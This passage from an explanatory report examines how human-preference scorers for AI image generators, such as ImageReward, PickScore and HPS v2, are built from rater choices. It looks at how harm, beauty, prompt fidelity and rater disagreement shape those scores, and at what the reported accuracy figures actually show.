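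The guidelines are more specific about nudity. According to one of the frequently asked questions, bare breasts are common in painting and sculpture, but people generally consider them inappropriate, "especially in the Chinese cultural environment". The answer, which doesn't mention China, allows nudity if the prompt calls for artistic creation but counts it as a violation in the case of real people. (All the images are generated, so this presumably means images that look like photographs.) Other researchers might have allowed nude photographs or forbidden nude paintings, and their annotators' rankings would have differed. This rule is openly about propriety, unlike the noodle rule, which classed a matter of manners as a drawing error.

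It is hard to tell how much these instructions affected the rankings. Annotators recorded harm using checkboxes for psychological discomfort, sexual content, violence and the defamation of groups, rather than a seven-point scale. They could mark an image as violent, but not how severe the violence was.

Annotators could take harm into account in the overall rating. Its question mentions harmlessness, and the lowest score is for an image that is useless or "can cause real damage". Rankings had to agree with ratings, so if an annotator gave an image a lower overall rating because it was harmful, its ranking had to be consistent with that rating. But a low rating doesn't show whether the problem was harm or a visual flaw, since a 3 out of 7 could equally be for a hand with six fingers.

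Judging by the checkboxes, harm came up far less often than bad drawing. Annotators marked body faults in 21.14% of images and unrealistic repetition in 3.16%. They found toxic, pornographic and violent content in some images, but marked none as violating protected groups. Xu and colleagues had more than 35,000 images, at least four for each of 8,878 prompts.

At least one of those images probably demeaned someone. The checkbox sets a high bar, because it is worded in terms of "unfair criticism" and showing a group as inferior or superior. It also applies to one image at a time, and some stereotypes are visible only across many images. When Abdel Magid and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a person with a disability", nearly 100% of the images contained a wheelchair. A picture of someone in a wheelchair isn't demeaning, but it is a fault that the generator produces hardly anything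 else. Annotators can't tick a box for that fault or correct it by ranking one wheelchair image above another.

Annotators could also skip a limited number of tasks, and the guidelines give gore, horror and pornography as acceptable reasons. The people most upset by a set of images were therefore the least likely to rank it.

Xu and colleagues say the finished model can select images that avoid toxic content, but they support this with examples and do not report how often it succeeds. So some moral judgement probably reached ImageReward's labels, mostly in the form the researchers prescribed, but there is no measurement of how much reached the scores.

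### Two images from one prompt

Even a strong concern about harm can affect a rater's choice only if one image in the pair is more harmful than the other. Xu and colleagues report that toxic, pornographic and violent content came mainly from the prompts, so if a prompt describes a massacre, both images will probably show one.

A little algebra shows what this does to training. Let $u(x,y)$ be how highly a rater values image $y$ for prompt $x$, and split it into three parts:

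$$u(x,y) = g(x,y) - h(x) - d(x,y)$$

Here $g$ covers everything unrelated to harm, such as beauty and prompt fidelity. The term $h(x)$ is the harm in the subject itself, which every image for that prompt shares, and $d(x,y)$ is any harm particular to one image. The difference between two images is then

$$u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2) = \big[g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2)\big] - \big[d(x,y_1)-d(x,y_2)\big]$$

and $h(x)$ has cancelled out. A rater who finds the subject abhorrent can therefore produce exactly the same data as one who finds it delightful. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help.

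That leaves $d(x,y)$, which probably varies mostly by accident, when one draw of the starting noise gives a bloodier or more insulting picture than another. Occasionally, a generator will miss the harmful part of a request and draw soldiers resting instead of a massacre. This is arguably the best thing to draw, but it follows the prompt poorly. The resting soldiers should usually win under ImageReward's rules, but under HPD v2's they should win only if they also look better.

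Suppose, for illustration, that harm decides 2% of pairs, and that the images in those pairs are otherwise evenly matched. A scorer that cannot detect harm would get half of these pairs right by chance. Its accuracy would be $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, or one percentage point, lower than that of an otherwise identical scorer that detects harm perfectly.

Kirstain and colleagues based PickScore's accuracy figure of 70.5% on 500 test examples. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to the luck of which examples were in the test, is about

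$$\sqrt{\frac{0.705 \times 0.295}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

or two percentage points. Under the 2% assumption, ten of the 500 examples would turn on harm, and the blind scorer would get about five of them wrong. Chance alone typically moves the total by about ten. The blindness would cost more if the harmful image were usually the more striking one, because the scorer would then do worse than guess. But even if it got all ten wrong, it would lose only two points, about one standard error.

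The published figure for PickScore is 70.5 ± 0.142. The margin is so small because it covers only the variation between three training runs with different random seeds, and not the uncertainty from the small test set. Kirstain and colleagues also used 500 validation examples to decide which version of the model to keep, so a version that had learned something about harm would not reliably have been chosen over one that had not.

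Larger test sets only partly solve the problem. ImageReward's test set has 6,399 comparisons, which would give a standard error of about 0.6 points if they were independent, but they come from only 466 prompts, so the true error is probably higher. HPD v2's test set has 153,000 choices, but if its prompts went through the same filters as the training prompts, harm may decide the choice in far fewer than 2% of its pairs.

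PickScore may still have learned something about harm. Under the same assumption, the preference would depend on harm in about 11,700 of its training examples, which might be enough to teach it a good deal. Its overall accuracy can't show whether it did. A proper test would need pairs selected because one image is more harmful than the other, as in some datasets built to record harm.

### From preferences to values

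Someone could accept all this and still argue that the choices reveal human values, because people act on what they value. On this view, if an image disgusts people or makes them ashamed, they will tend to choose the other one, whether or not a guideline mentions harm or they could explain why. Over hundreds of thousands of choices these reactions should add up, and a model trained to predict the choices will have to learn them.

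This is a version of the economists' idea of revealed preference, that what people choose shows what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers adopted the idea and adapted it to people who sometimes choose badly. In the most common model, the probability of choosing an option $c$ grows with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]}$$

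$\beta$ sets how reliably a person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the best option more consistently. This is the same formula PickScore uses to turn a pair of scores into a probability, if the two images have known utilities and the score $s$ equals $\beta U$. PickScore's training can therefore be read as treating each click as noisy evidence of how much a user values an image.

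The argument seems partly right, since some Pick-a-Pic users have probably rejected images for being cruel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the approach, acknowledge that assuming people act to satisfy their preferences has been "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. But we can't always tell from a choice which values influenced it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference is a "thin" concept, meaning that it ranks one option above another and carries no further information. A preference can be a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better, and the image datasets mix all three. A Discord user who sent an image back for refinement showed a disposition to choose it. A Pick-a-Pic user clicked the image they liked, and an ImageReward annotator gave something closer to a considered judgement. Values such as beauty and humour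 are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it.

One proposal is to model a decision as a process in which a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides. A rater might judge two portraits for beauty, prompt fidelity and decency, settle how much each matters in this case, and click. Pick-a-Pic records only the click, and the ImageReward model is trained only on the final ranking. ImageReward's annotators also followed guidelines that determined some of the weighing in advance.

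The labels don't record people's reasons, which matters most when a scorer is used on a new kind of picture. Suppose Ana and Ben both reject a crudely drawn, insulting caricature, Ana because it is insulting and Ben because it is badly drawn. When they then compare a superbly painted but insulting portrait with a dull, respectful one, Ana chooses the respectful portrait and Ben chooses the insulting one. A scorer trained only on their first choice has no basis for ranking either portrait higher.

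A defender of revealed preference can reply that the scorer needs the second comparison as well, and that choices would separate beauty from decency given enough pairs in which the more beautiful image is the less decent one. This is a good reply if the dataset contains such pairs, but developers hope their filters will keep out beautifully made pictures of harmful things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that an AI system could in principle infer values from decisions, though they warn that decisions alone may not contain enough information.

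Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people cannot always weigh their values on a single scale, a problem that more data would not solve. A rater may find one image magnificent but degrading and the other decent but lifeless, and be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap. In Pick-a-Pic the rater would probably declare a tie, and the training loss would push the two scores together as if the images were equally good. In ImageReward a tied pair produces no training example, so the model learns nothing from it.

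A more basic problem in the Pick-a-Pic audit is that the standard for rejecting abusive images did not come from people's choices. If choices were the measure of what people value, the choices that favoured those images would count too, and in practice nobody accepts this. Kirstain and colleagues had already excluded banned users, and they were right to take the dataset offline when they learned what was in it.

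Almost everyone would very likely condemn those images if asked, and in that sense the standard does reflect human preferences. But that preference is about which images should exist, while the app asked people which of two images they personally preferred.

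## How much of a choice is beauty and how much is fidelity to the prompt?

Most of the datasets do not record why a rater preferred an image, but the choices give some indication. If a scorer that measures only one quality predicts the choices well, that quality, or something that usually accompanies it, probably influenced the raters. Two scorers that can be used this way are CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, and LAION's aesthetic predictor, which rates how good an image looks without using the prompt.

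Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", and one of the two images has no bicycle. CLIP should give that image a lower score. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so it can only give a higher score to the better-looking picture.

The two measures overlap a little. One Pick-a-Pic user asked for an "award winning" portrait of Darth Vader, and a handsome image probably fits that prompt better than a plain one, so CLIP may score a beautiful image higher when the prompt asks for beauty. A low accuracy could mean that raters ignored the quality, that the two images had about equal amounts of it, or that the probe measures it badly.

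The table gives the percentage of choices that each scorer predicted correctly on three test sets. Kirstain and colleagues measured the Pick-a-Pic figures. The lower of the two CLIP figures on ImageReward's test set comes from Xu and colleagues, and the rest come from Wu and colleagues.

| Predictor | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 56.8 | 50 | 50 |
| CLIP | 60.8 | 54.8 or 57.1 | 65.1 |
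| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 |
| Another person | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| HPS (first version) | 66.7 | 61.2 | 77.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| HPS v2 | not tested | 65.7 | 83.3 |

### How ties raise the scores on Pick-a-Pic

Random guessing gets 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because of how Kirstain and colleagues score ties. A scorer earns one point when its prediction matches the user's label, half a point when only one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. A prediction counts as a tie when the scorer's probabilities for the two images differ by less than a set threshold.

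Let $\tau$ be the share of pairs that users called ties. Suppose a guesser declares a tie with probability $q$ and otherwise picks an image at random. On pairs with a winner, it averages half a point whatever it does. On tied pairs, it earns one point for declaring a tie and half a point for picking an image. Its expected score is

$$\tfrac12(1-\tau) + \tau\left(q + \tfrac12(1-q)\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\tau q}{2}$$

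A score of 56.8% means that $\tau q$ is 0.136, so users must have declared ties in at least 13.6% of the test pairs. The share is exactly 13.6% if the guesser always declares a tie, which is the best strategy without any information.

The aesthetic predictor also scored 56.8%. Kirstain and colleagues tuned the tie threshold separately for each scorer, and the aesthetic predictor may have scored best when it labeled nearly every pair a tie. If 13.6% of the pairs are ties, a scorer that always picks a winner has to be right on about 58% of the remaining pairs to reach 56.8%. The result therefore rules out a strong link between the predictor's ratings and users' choices, but not a weak one.

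CLIP did four points better than guessing, so prompt fidelity seems to have had some influence on people's choices, though the standard error on this small test set is about two points.

A larger comparison also suggests that CLIP captures only a small part of what users wanted. Kirstain and colleagues used 14,000 user choices to rank 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. They then replaced the users' choices with each scorer's predictions and ranked the combinations again. CLIP's ranking correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.31, compared with 0.79 for PickScore.

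### What "superhuman" means

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it scored 2.5 points higher than human experts on this test. They explain that the experts did not know the user's context, idea or motivation.

PickScore didn't have this information either, but it was trained on more than half a million choices from this group of users, while the experts had to rely on their own taste and guesses about what strangers would prefer.

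A model can predict people's choices better than another person can, just by predicting the majority's choice. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of people prefer the same image. Two people chosen at random will then agree $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be right 75% of the time. Wu and colleagues make this point about HPS v2, which predicted annotators' choices better than another annotator did. When they compared a single annotator with the annotators' averaged ranking, agreement was 85.0%, slightly above HPS v2's accuracy.

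The scoring also gave PickScore an advantage. Kirstain and colleagues tuned its tie threshold to maximize its score, but let the experts declare ties when they wanted to. The difference of 2.5 points amounts to only about 12 of the 500 examples, so a different sample of prompts might have reversed it.

"Superhuman" therefore means that PickScore judges what users want somewhat better than a stranger does, and the evidence even for that is thin. It doesn't mean that PickScore judges this better than the users themselves. A fairer test would show users the same pairs again and see how often they repeated their choices, but Kirstain and colleagues do not report one.

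### Beauty at the expense of the prompt

Kirstain and colleagues looked at examples where PickScore and CLIP disagreed, and noticed that PickScore often gave the more attractive image the higher score, sometimes even when that image was less faithful to the prompt. They don't say how often this happened. Since PickScore began as a copy of CLIP, the shift must have come from training on users' choices.

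Kirstain and colleagues got a more favourable result when they generated a hundred images per prompt, using five starting noises and 20 templates, some of which added phrases such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning". They then took the image that each scorer ranked highest. PickScore's top image had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP's for 68.5% of prompts, and a higher CLIP score than the aesthetic predictor's for 90.5%. After looking at some of the images, they judged that PickScore's top images were typically both more attractive and closer to the prompt.

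These percentages are less impressive than they sound. CLIP doesn't select for beauty and the aesthetic predictor doesn't select for prompt fidelity, so PickScore only had to beat each scorer on the quality that scorer leaves out. PickScore was also fine-tuned from CLIP, so we should expect it to do well on CLIP's own measure.

People preferred the image PickScore chose to the aesthetic predictor's choice 85.1% of the time, and to CLIP's 71.3% of the time. Choosing on looks alone therefore worked worse than choosing on prompt fidelity alone, at least with a hundred candidates. That many candidates probably include some beautiful images that have little to do with the prompt, and the aesthetic predictor can choose one of them because it scores images without considering the prompt. Such a mismatch is less likely with only two candidates.

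The phrases added by the templates usually seem to have made the images less appealing. PickScore's picks beat random images from the templates 82.0% of the time, but beat random images from the plain prompt only 71.4% of the time.

### Blending the two scorers

How much prompt fidelity appears to matter to annotators depends on how well a model measures it. On ImageReward's test set, Xu and colleagues report that CLIP predicted annotators' preferences with 54.8% accuracy and the aesthetic predictor with 57.4%, which might suggest that beauty mattered slightly more than prompt fidelity. Wu and colleagues got 57.1% with a larger version of CLIP, which almost eliminates the difference.

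In a separate test, annotators chose the best of eight images for each of 371 prompts. The aesthetic predictor ranked the annotators' favourite first 30.7% of the time, CLIP 27.2% and ImageReward 39.6%. Chance would give 12.5%.

Xu and colleagues also tried combining the two simple scorers. A blend of this kind has the form

$$s_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{aesthetic}}$$

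where $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to looks. The best blends predicted the annotators' choices more accurately than either scorer alone. If CLIP and the aesthetic predictor had been picking up the same thing, blending them would have added little, so the choices probably reflect both beauty and prompt fidelity.

Even so, the blends remained much less accurate than ImageReward. Adding CLIP or the aesthetic predictor to ImageReward improved accuracy only slightly, which suggests that ImageReward already captured most of what they measure.

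The rest of ImageReward's advantage may come from a third quality. Freedom from visible faults is a good candidate, since the annotators marked so many malformed bodies. But ImageReward may also just measure beauty and prompt fidelity better, because it was trained on choices about the same kind of images, made by annotators who followed the same guidelines.

The annotators may not have fully separated beauty from fidelity to the prompt. The images that the aesthetic predictor ranked last got lower ratings than those that CLIP or BLIP ranked last. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to judge whether a very poor image shows the right object. If a dog is so badly drawn that it could be a sheep, an annotator may mark the image down for both quality and prompt fidelity.

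### Judging the image or recognising the generator

On HPD v2, by contrast, the aesthetic predictor's accuracy was 76.8%, close to the 78.1% accuracy with which one annotator's choices predicted another's. CLIP reached only 65.1%. Taken at face value, this means someone who never read the prompts could predict an annotator's choices nearly as well as another annotator could.

The HPD v2 guidelines put looks before prompt fidelity, which would help to explain this result. But the result could also come from the test set's many pairings of strong and weak generators, because a scorer that recognises a weak generator's typical output can predict most choices without judging the particular image.

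A made-up example shows how far this could go. Suppose that half of the pairs match a strong generator with a weak one, and that annotators choose the strong generator's image in 95% of them. In the other half, the generators are equally good. A scorer that can identify the generator but has no other information will have an accuracy of

$$0.5\times0.95 + 0.5\times0.5 = 72.5\%$$

Wu and colleagues report HPS v2's accuracy separately for each pair of generators, and it varies widely. It was 98.8% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, an early diffusion model from OpenAI, and averaged about 92% across the eight pairs that included GLIDE. It averaged only about 75% for pairs drawn from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2, even though HPS v2 was trained on images from those four.

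The images from GLIDE and two of the other weak generators were also 256 pixels wide, while Stable Diffusion's were 512. Annotators may have rejected some of these images because they looked small or soft. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the effect of resolution.

The images in ImageReward's test set, unlike those in HPD v2, all come from Stable Diffusion. The same aesthetic predictor scored 57.4% on this set, about 19 points lower than on HPD v2, while CLIP's score fell by only eight points. A large part of the aesthetic predictor's success on HPD v2 may therefore come from the mixture of generators, although the two datasets also differ in prompts, annotators and guidelines.

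*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later project with the same lead author as ImageReward, tested several scorers on pairs of images both made by Stable Diffusion XL. With ties dropped, HPS v2 agreed with people only 55.6% of the time, compared with 83.3% on HPD v2. PickScore agreed 57.6% of the time and ImageReward 56.5%.

This is consistent with the scorers mostly recognising generators, but there are other possible explanations. Two images from the same generator are usually closer in quality, so people's choices between them are less consistent and harder to predict. The prompts and raters also differed, and the test had only 500 pairs.

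The HPD v2 figures are also in some doubt. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.2% for CLIP and 72.6% for the aesthetic predictor on the same test set, which reduces the gap from almost 12 points to 1.4. The two teams may have used different versions of the scorers. HPD v2 is therefore weak evidence that beauty matters much more than prompt fidelity.

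A result from outside the pairwise tests is also evidence against beauty counting for nearly everything. Wu and colleagues found that CogView2 makes images of high aesthetic quality but is worse at following instructions. When the ImageReward researchers ranked the best images from six generators for 100 real users' prompts, CogView2 came last with 74 wins, and the next worst had 340. The researchers were following guidelines they had written themselves, but CogView2's aesthetic quality evidently did not keep it out of last place.

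### Asking about each quality separately

Instead of inferring the reasons from overall choices, researchers can ask raters about each quality. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, did this for 918,315 pairs of images. Three annotators judged each pair, rating both images from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- *Aesthetics* covers composition, colour, light, style and atmosphere.
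- *Detail quality* covers fine textures and faults such as distorted hands or blur, so it is close to what this report calls image quality.
- *Semantic alignment* is prompt fidelity.
- *Overall assessment* combines the other three with the annotator's personal preference.

None of the dimensions asks whether an image is harmful or demeaning.

Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to train the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS). The model starts from CLIP and takes the prompt, the image, and a list of words describing the dimension to be judged. For aesthetics, the list includes "light", "color" and "tone", and for detail quality it includes "hands" and "texture". The model compares these words with the prompt and masks the irrelevant parts of the prompt. If the prompt asks for an alpaca in a pink suit, the aesthetic score depends more on "pink" and the detail score more on "alpaca".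 The training loss is PickScore's loss summed over the dimensions.

The ratings let us check whether CLIP and the aesthetic predictor measure what they are supposed to. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with annotators on each dimension.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Semantic alignment | Detail quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
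| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The two simple scorers predict the overall choice about equally well, though each does best by a wide margin on the quality it measures. So neither beauty nor prompt fidelity clearly dominates people's choices in this dataset.

The aesthetic predictor also identified the image that better matched the prompt 69.4% of the time, although it never received the prompt, so its scores must correlate with prompt fidelity. In four-fifths of the pairs, the two images came from different generators, and the better generator may often have produced an image that was both prettier and more faithful. Annotators also rated all the qualities of a pair together, so liking an image may have made them more generous about how well it matched the prompt. In either case, a probe's accuracy is not the share of choices decided by the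 quality it measures.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with PickScore's design on their own data. It gives each image a single score, which agreed with the overall choice 70.7% of the time, with aesthetics 71.1%, with semantic alignment 70.8% and with detail quality only 57.5%. Overall preference thus seems about equally related to beauty and prompt fidelity, and much less related to fine detail.

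MPS starts from the same version of CLIP and correctly predicts 85.2% of the detail judgements, so CLIP-based models can detect small faults. Zhang and colleagues conclude that improving an image on one dimension may worsen it on another, and that a single score cannot represent every dimension.

MPS predicts each separate quality about ten points better than it predicts the overall choice. People may largely agree about which image is prettier and which is closer to the prompt, but differ over which of these matters more. Zhang and colleagues' definition of overall assessment allows for such differences because it includes personal preference.

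The comparison's figures for HPS and HPS v2 differ by at most 0.01 on every dimension, even though these are separate models trained on different data. One row is probably a mistake, and other figures in the comparison could be wrong too.

### Sixty-one questions about an image

VisionReward divides preference much more finely. Xu and colleagues defined five dimensions for images, split them into 18 sub-dimensions, and turned these into 61 yes-or-no questions. Annotators answered the questions for 48,000 images, and the researchers trained a vision-language model to do the same. The final score is a weighted sum:

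$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[A_i = \text{yes}]$$

where $A_i$ is the answer to question $i$, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $w_i$ is the weight of the question. The researchers found the weights by logistic regression on pairs for which they already knew people's choices. If a question has a large weight, its answer has a large effect on the predicted choice. This makes VisionReward easier to interpret than PickScore, which gives no breakdown of its score.

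The model was 81.7% accurate on HPD v2 and 59.5% accurate on the pairs made only with Stable Diffusion XL. Its accuracy improved as the researchers added questions, so people's choices seem to depend on more than a couple of broad qualities.

But the weights may not measure what caused the choices. Xu and colleagues fitted them to 24,000 pairs from HPD v2 and 20,000 from ImageReward's dataset. If images from strong generators are sharper, better composed and more faithful to the prompt, the regression cannot reliably separate the effects of these qualities on annotators' choices. The weights could also reflect the rule in both sets of guidelines that image quality usually comes first.

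Xu and colleagues also used VisionReward to examine 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, where users had no such rule. They compared the model's answers for preferred and rejected images and found biases on several of the 18 sub-dimensions. But the comparison relies on the model's answers about the images, not on users' own explanations of their choices.

### Whether better generators have changed the balance

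Most of these results come from generators released in 2023 or earlier, when annotators often chose between a reasonable picture and one with a mangled body. As generators improve, such obvious faults should decide fewer choices, leaving more to taste or to small differences in prompt fidelity. It is hard to predict which of these has gained more. Prompt fidelity might decide more choices if every generator makes attractive pictures, but taste might if every generator also follows prompts well.

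The newer datasets don't settle this. Ma and colleagues included images from FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3 and other newer generators in HPDv3, but asked annotators for one overall choice. The dataset also covers a wide range of image quality, so a scorer can again do well by recognising where an image came from.

Training only on pairs with high annotator agreement probably also left out the most informative ones. If one image is prettier and the other follows the prompt better, people will often disagree about which they prefer, so the pair is likely to be dropped. In the pairs that remain, one image will tend to be better in most respects.

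The VisionReward test on Stable Diffusion XL included VQAScore, which measures prompt fidelity by asking a vision-language model whether the image shows what the prompt describes. VQAScore agreed with people 56.5% of the time, about the same as HPS v2 and PickScore. This result doesn't suggest that prompt fidelity had become the main consideration, but it is limited evidence, because a test with 500 pairs could easily have missed a moderate change.

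It remains unclear whether stronger image generators have changed how much beauty and prompt fidelity each influence raters' choices. To find out, researchers could show the same raters pairs of images made from the same prompts, with some pairs from an older generator and others from a newer one, and ask about beauty, prompt fidelity and overall preference separately. Taking both images in each pair from the same generator would prevent differences between generators from deciding the result.

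## What happens to disagreement when the choices become one score?

Two people who look at the same pair of images often choose differently, but a reward model gives each image a single score for everyone. The information lost depends on how often people disagree, and on whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them clicked carelessly.

### How often raters agree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. The researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

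An agreement of 65.3% can describe very different situations. Raters might split about 78% to 22% on every pair, or they might be unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the other 69%.

Agreement among the general public would probably be lower, because Xu and colleagues turned away candidates who disagreed with them too often and gave the rest the same rules. They also took ImageReward's test set from annotators who agreed with them more than others did, so the model's 65.1% accuracy measures how well it predicts those annotators' choices.

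They report that a single annotator agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than with another single annotator. This is hard to believe, because if everyone picks a winner, annotators must agree with the majority at least as often as with each other. Tied votes may have counted as disagreements.

For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues report agreement separately for each pair of generators. It ranges from 61.6% for FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP, two older systems, to 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE. They found that agreement was lower when the two generators were similar in quality.

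Overall agreement is much higher on HPD v2, at 78.1%, than on ImageReward, largely because HPD v2's test set includes weaker generators. Across the six pairings of the four test-set generators also used for training, agreement averages 65%, almost exactly the figure for ImageReward's annotators. People therefore disagree about as often in both projects when neither image comes from an obviously worse generator.

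### One rater per pair

Most of the training data cannot show this disagreement because only one person judged each pair, as in Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2's training set. ImageReward's dataset also used one annotator per ranking, although an inspector checked the work. Xu and colleagues suggest that using several annotators might give more consistent labels.

Suppose the dataset records that someone preferred a murky picture of a castle to a bright one. They may like murky pictures, or they may have clicked the wrong image. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their datasheet that it is usually hard to tell noise from a difference in aesthetic standards.

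HPD v2's test set is more informative because ten annotators ranked every group, which shows where opinion is divided. If seven of them prefer image A and three prefer image B, it may be that seven people would always choose A and three would always choose B, or that all ten lean towards A and each chooses it 70% of the time. Asking everyone again would distinguish these cases. People with fixed tastes would all repeat their choices, while people who lean towards A would repeat theirs only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time.

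Researchers could also compare one person's choices across many pairs to help tell taste from carelessness. Careless clicks should form no pattern, but someone who likes murky pictures of castles will probably like murky pictures of forests too. HPD v2 does not record who made each choice, so researchers cannot make this comparison with its data.

### What the loss does with a 70/30 split

Suppose that 70% of people always prefer image A and 30% always prefer image B. Let $\Delta = s_A - s_B$ be the difference between the two scores. Over many raters, the average training loss is

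$$L(\Delta) = -0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta)-0.7$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.7$, which gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The reward model now correctly predicts that a randomly chosen rater has a 70% chance of preferring A. The scores preserve the size of the split, but they don't show who prefers B. They would be the same if every rater wavered between the two images and chose A 70% of the time.

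The split disappears when a developer tunes a generator to maximise the score. If the generator produces A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its expected score is

$$q\,s_A+(1-q)\,s_B = s_B + 0.85\,q$$

This is highest when $q=1$, so the generator produces only A. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49, because A would still have the higher score, though only by 0.04.

Developers often soften this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best the tuned generator can do is to produce each image with probability

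$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator's probability. Suppose the original produced A and B equally often. With $\beta=1$, the tuned generator produces B 30% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it produces B about once in 4,800 images. How much of the minority's choice remains therefore depends on a setting that the developer picks, as well as on how many people preferred B.

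### Predicting the average and serving everyone

Always producing A is sensible if the developer can show only one image and knows nothing about the user. It gives 70% of people the image they prefer. Producing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time would give only 58% of people their preferred image. The developer could satisfy everyone by showing both images or by knowing which group each user belongs to.

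It also matters whether the same people lose each time, which can't be seen from a single score. If a different 30% prefer B on every prompt, everyone gets what they want most of the time. But if B is always the image with quieter colours, people who like quiet colours lose every time.

The image with the highest score may be the favourite of relatively few people. For example, people might compare a vivid image, a muted one and a bland compromise. If 40% rank them vivid, bland, muted, another 40% rank them muted, bland, vivid, and the other 20% like the bland one best, the bland image beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. It gets the highest score, although 80% of people prefer one of the other images.

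Wu and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that people's preferences vary but their average reflects a general tendency. This is a good defence of using HPS v2 as a benchmark, because someone comparing two generators over thousands of prompts wants to know which one people usually prefer. It is a weaker defence of tuning a generator on the score, because people with minority tastes then get fewer of the images they like, or none.

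Xu and colleagues concede that one reward model cannot represent the range of human aesthetics, and they suggest training a variety of reward models and limiting the use of any single one. To represent that range, each model would have to learn from different people or predict something different. Training several models on the same pooled choices would not be enough.

### Giving minority choices less weight

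Some researchers treat unusual choices mainly as an obstacle to training. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that built MPS) call them minority samples and say they include both mistakes and real differences in taste. One pair of images in Pick-a-Pic was generated from a prompt for a fantasy illustration of "a human girl who used to be a cat". When the researchers showed the pair to 25 people, 18 preferred the image the dataset records as the loser.

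They tested the effect of such labels on Diffusion-DPO, a method that tunes a generator directly on recorded choices, without a separate reward model. They reversed 20% of the Pick-a-Pic labels at random and tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result. Its images had an average ImageReward score of 0.00, compared with 0.16 with the original labels and −0.15 before any tuning. Reversing the labels therefore eliminated about half of the improvement.

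Randomly reversing choices is a reasonable way to simulate careless clicking, but not differences in taste. Someone who prefers flat colours disagrees with the majority in a consistent way, which a generator could learn from.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive-DPO, tries to detect minority choices during training and give them less weight. It keeps several versions of the generator from different stages of training and works out which image each version favours. For each pair it calculates $c$, which is high when the versions tend to disagree with the recorded choice, and $s$, which is high when they differ in how strongly they favour one image. The pair's weight is then

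$$W = \frac{1}{1+k\,s\,c}$$

where $k$ is 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If $s\,c$ is 0.5, the pair counts one-sixth as much as a pair for which it is zero. A second term makes the generator learn more strongly from pairs that look like majority choices.

The researchers call $c$ "intra-annotator confidence" and $s$ "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses information about annotators. Because the two are multiplied, a pair keeps nearly its full weight when all versions disagree with its label to the same degree, since $s$ is then close to zero. The measure still has some value, because in a test with 20% of the labels reversed, pairs with a higher $s\,c$ were more likely to have a reversed label.

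Using the original Pick-a-Pic labels, Adaptive-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score to 0.43, compared with 0.16 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The advantage was much smaller with the larger Stable Diffusion XL, 0.95 against 0.87. The tuned generators also did better on PickScore and HPS.

These scorers all measure average taste, so the results suggest that Adaptive-DPO serves the majority better. The results are not evidence that it helps the other seven people who looked at the cat-girl. If the method correctly identifies their choice as a minority one, the generator will learn less from it.

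### Scores for individual people

Another approach is to predict each person's choices separately, which requires several choices from each person. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Model* (2025) groups Pick-a-Pic's records by user ID, with 2,267 users for training and 70 for testing. It reports that general scorers predict individuals' choices poorly.

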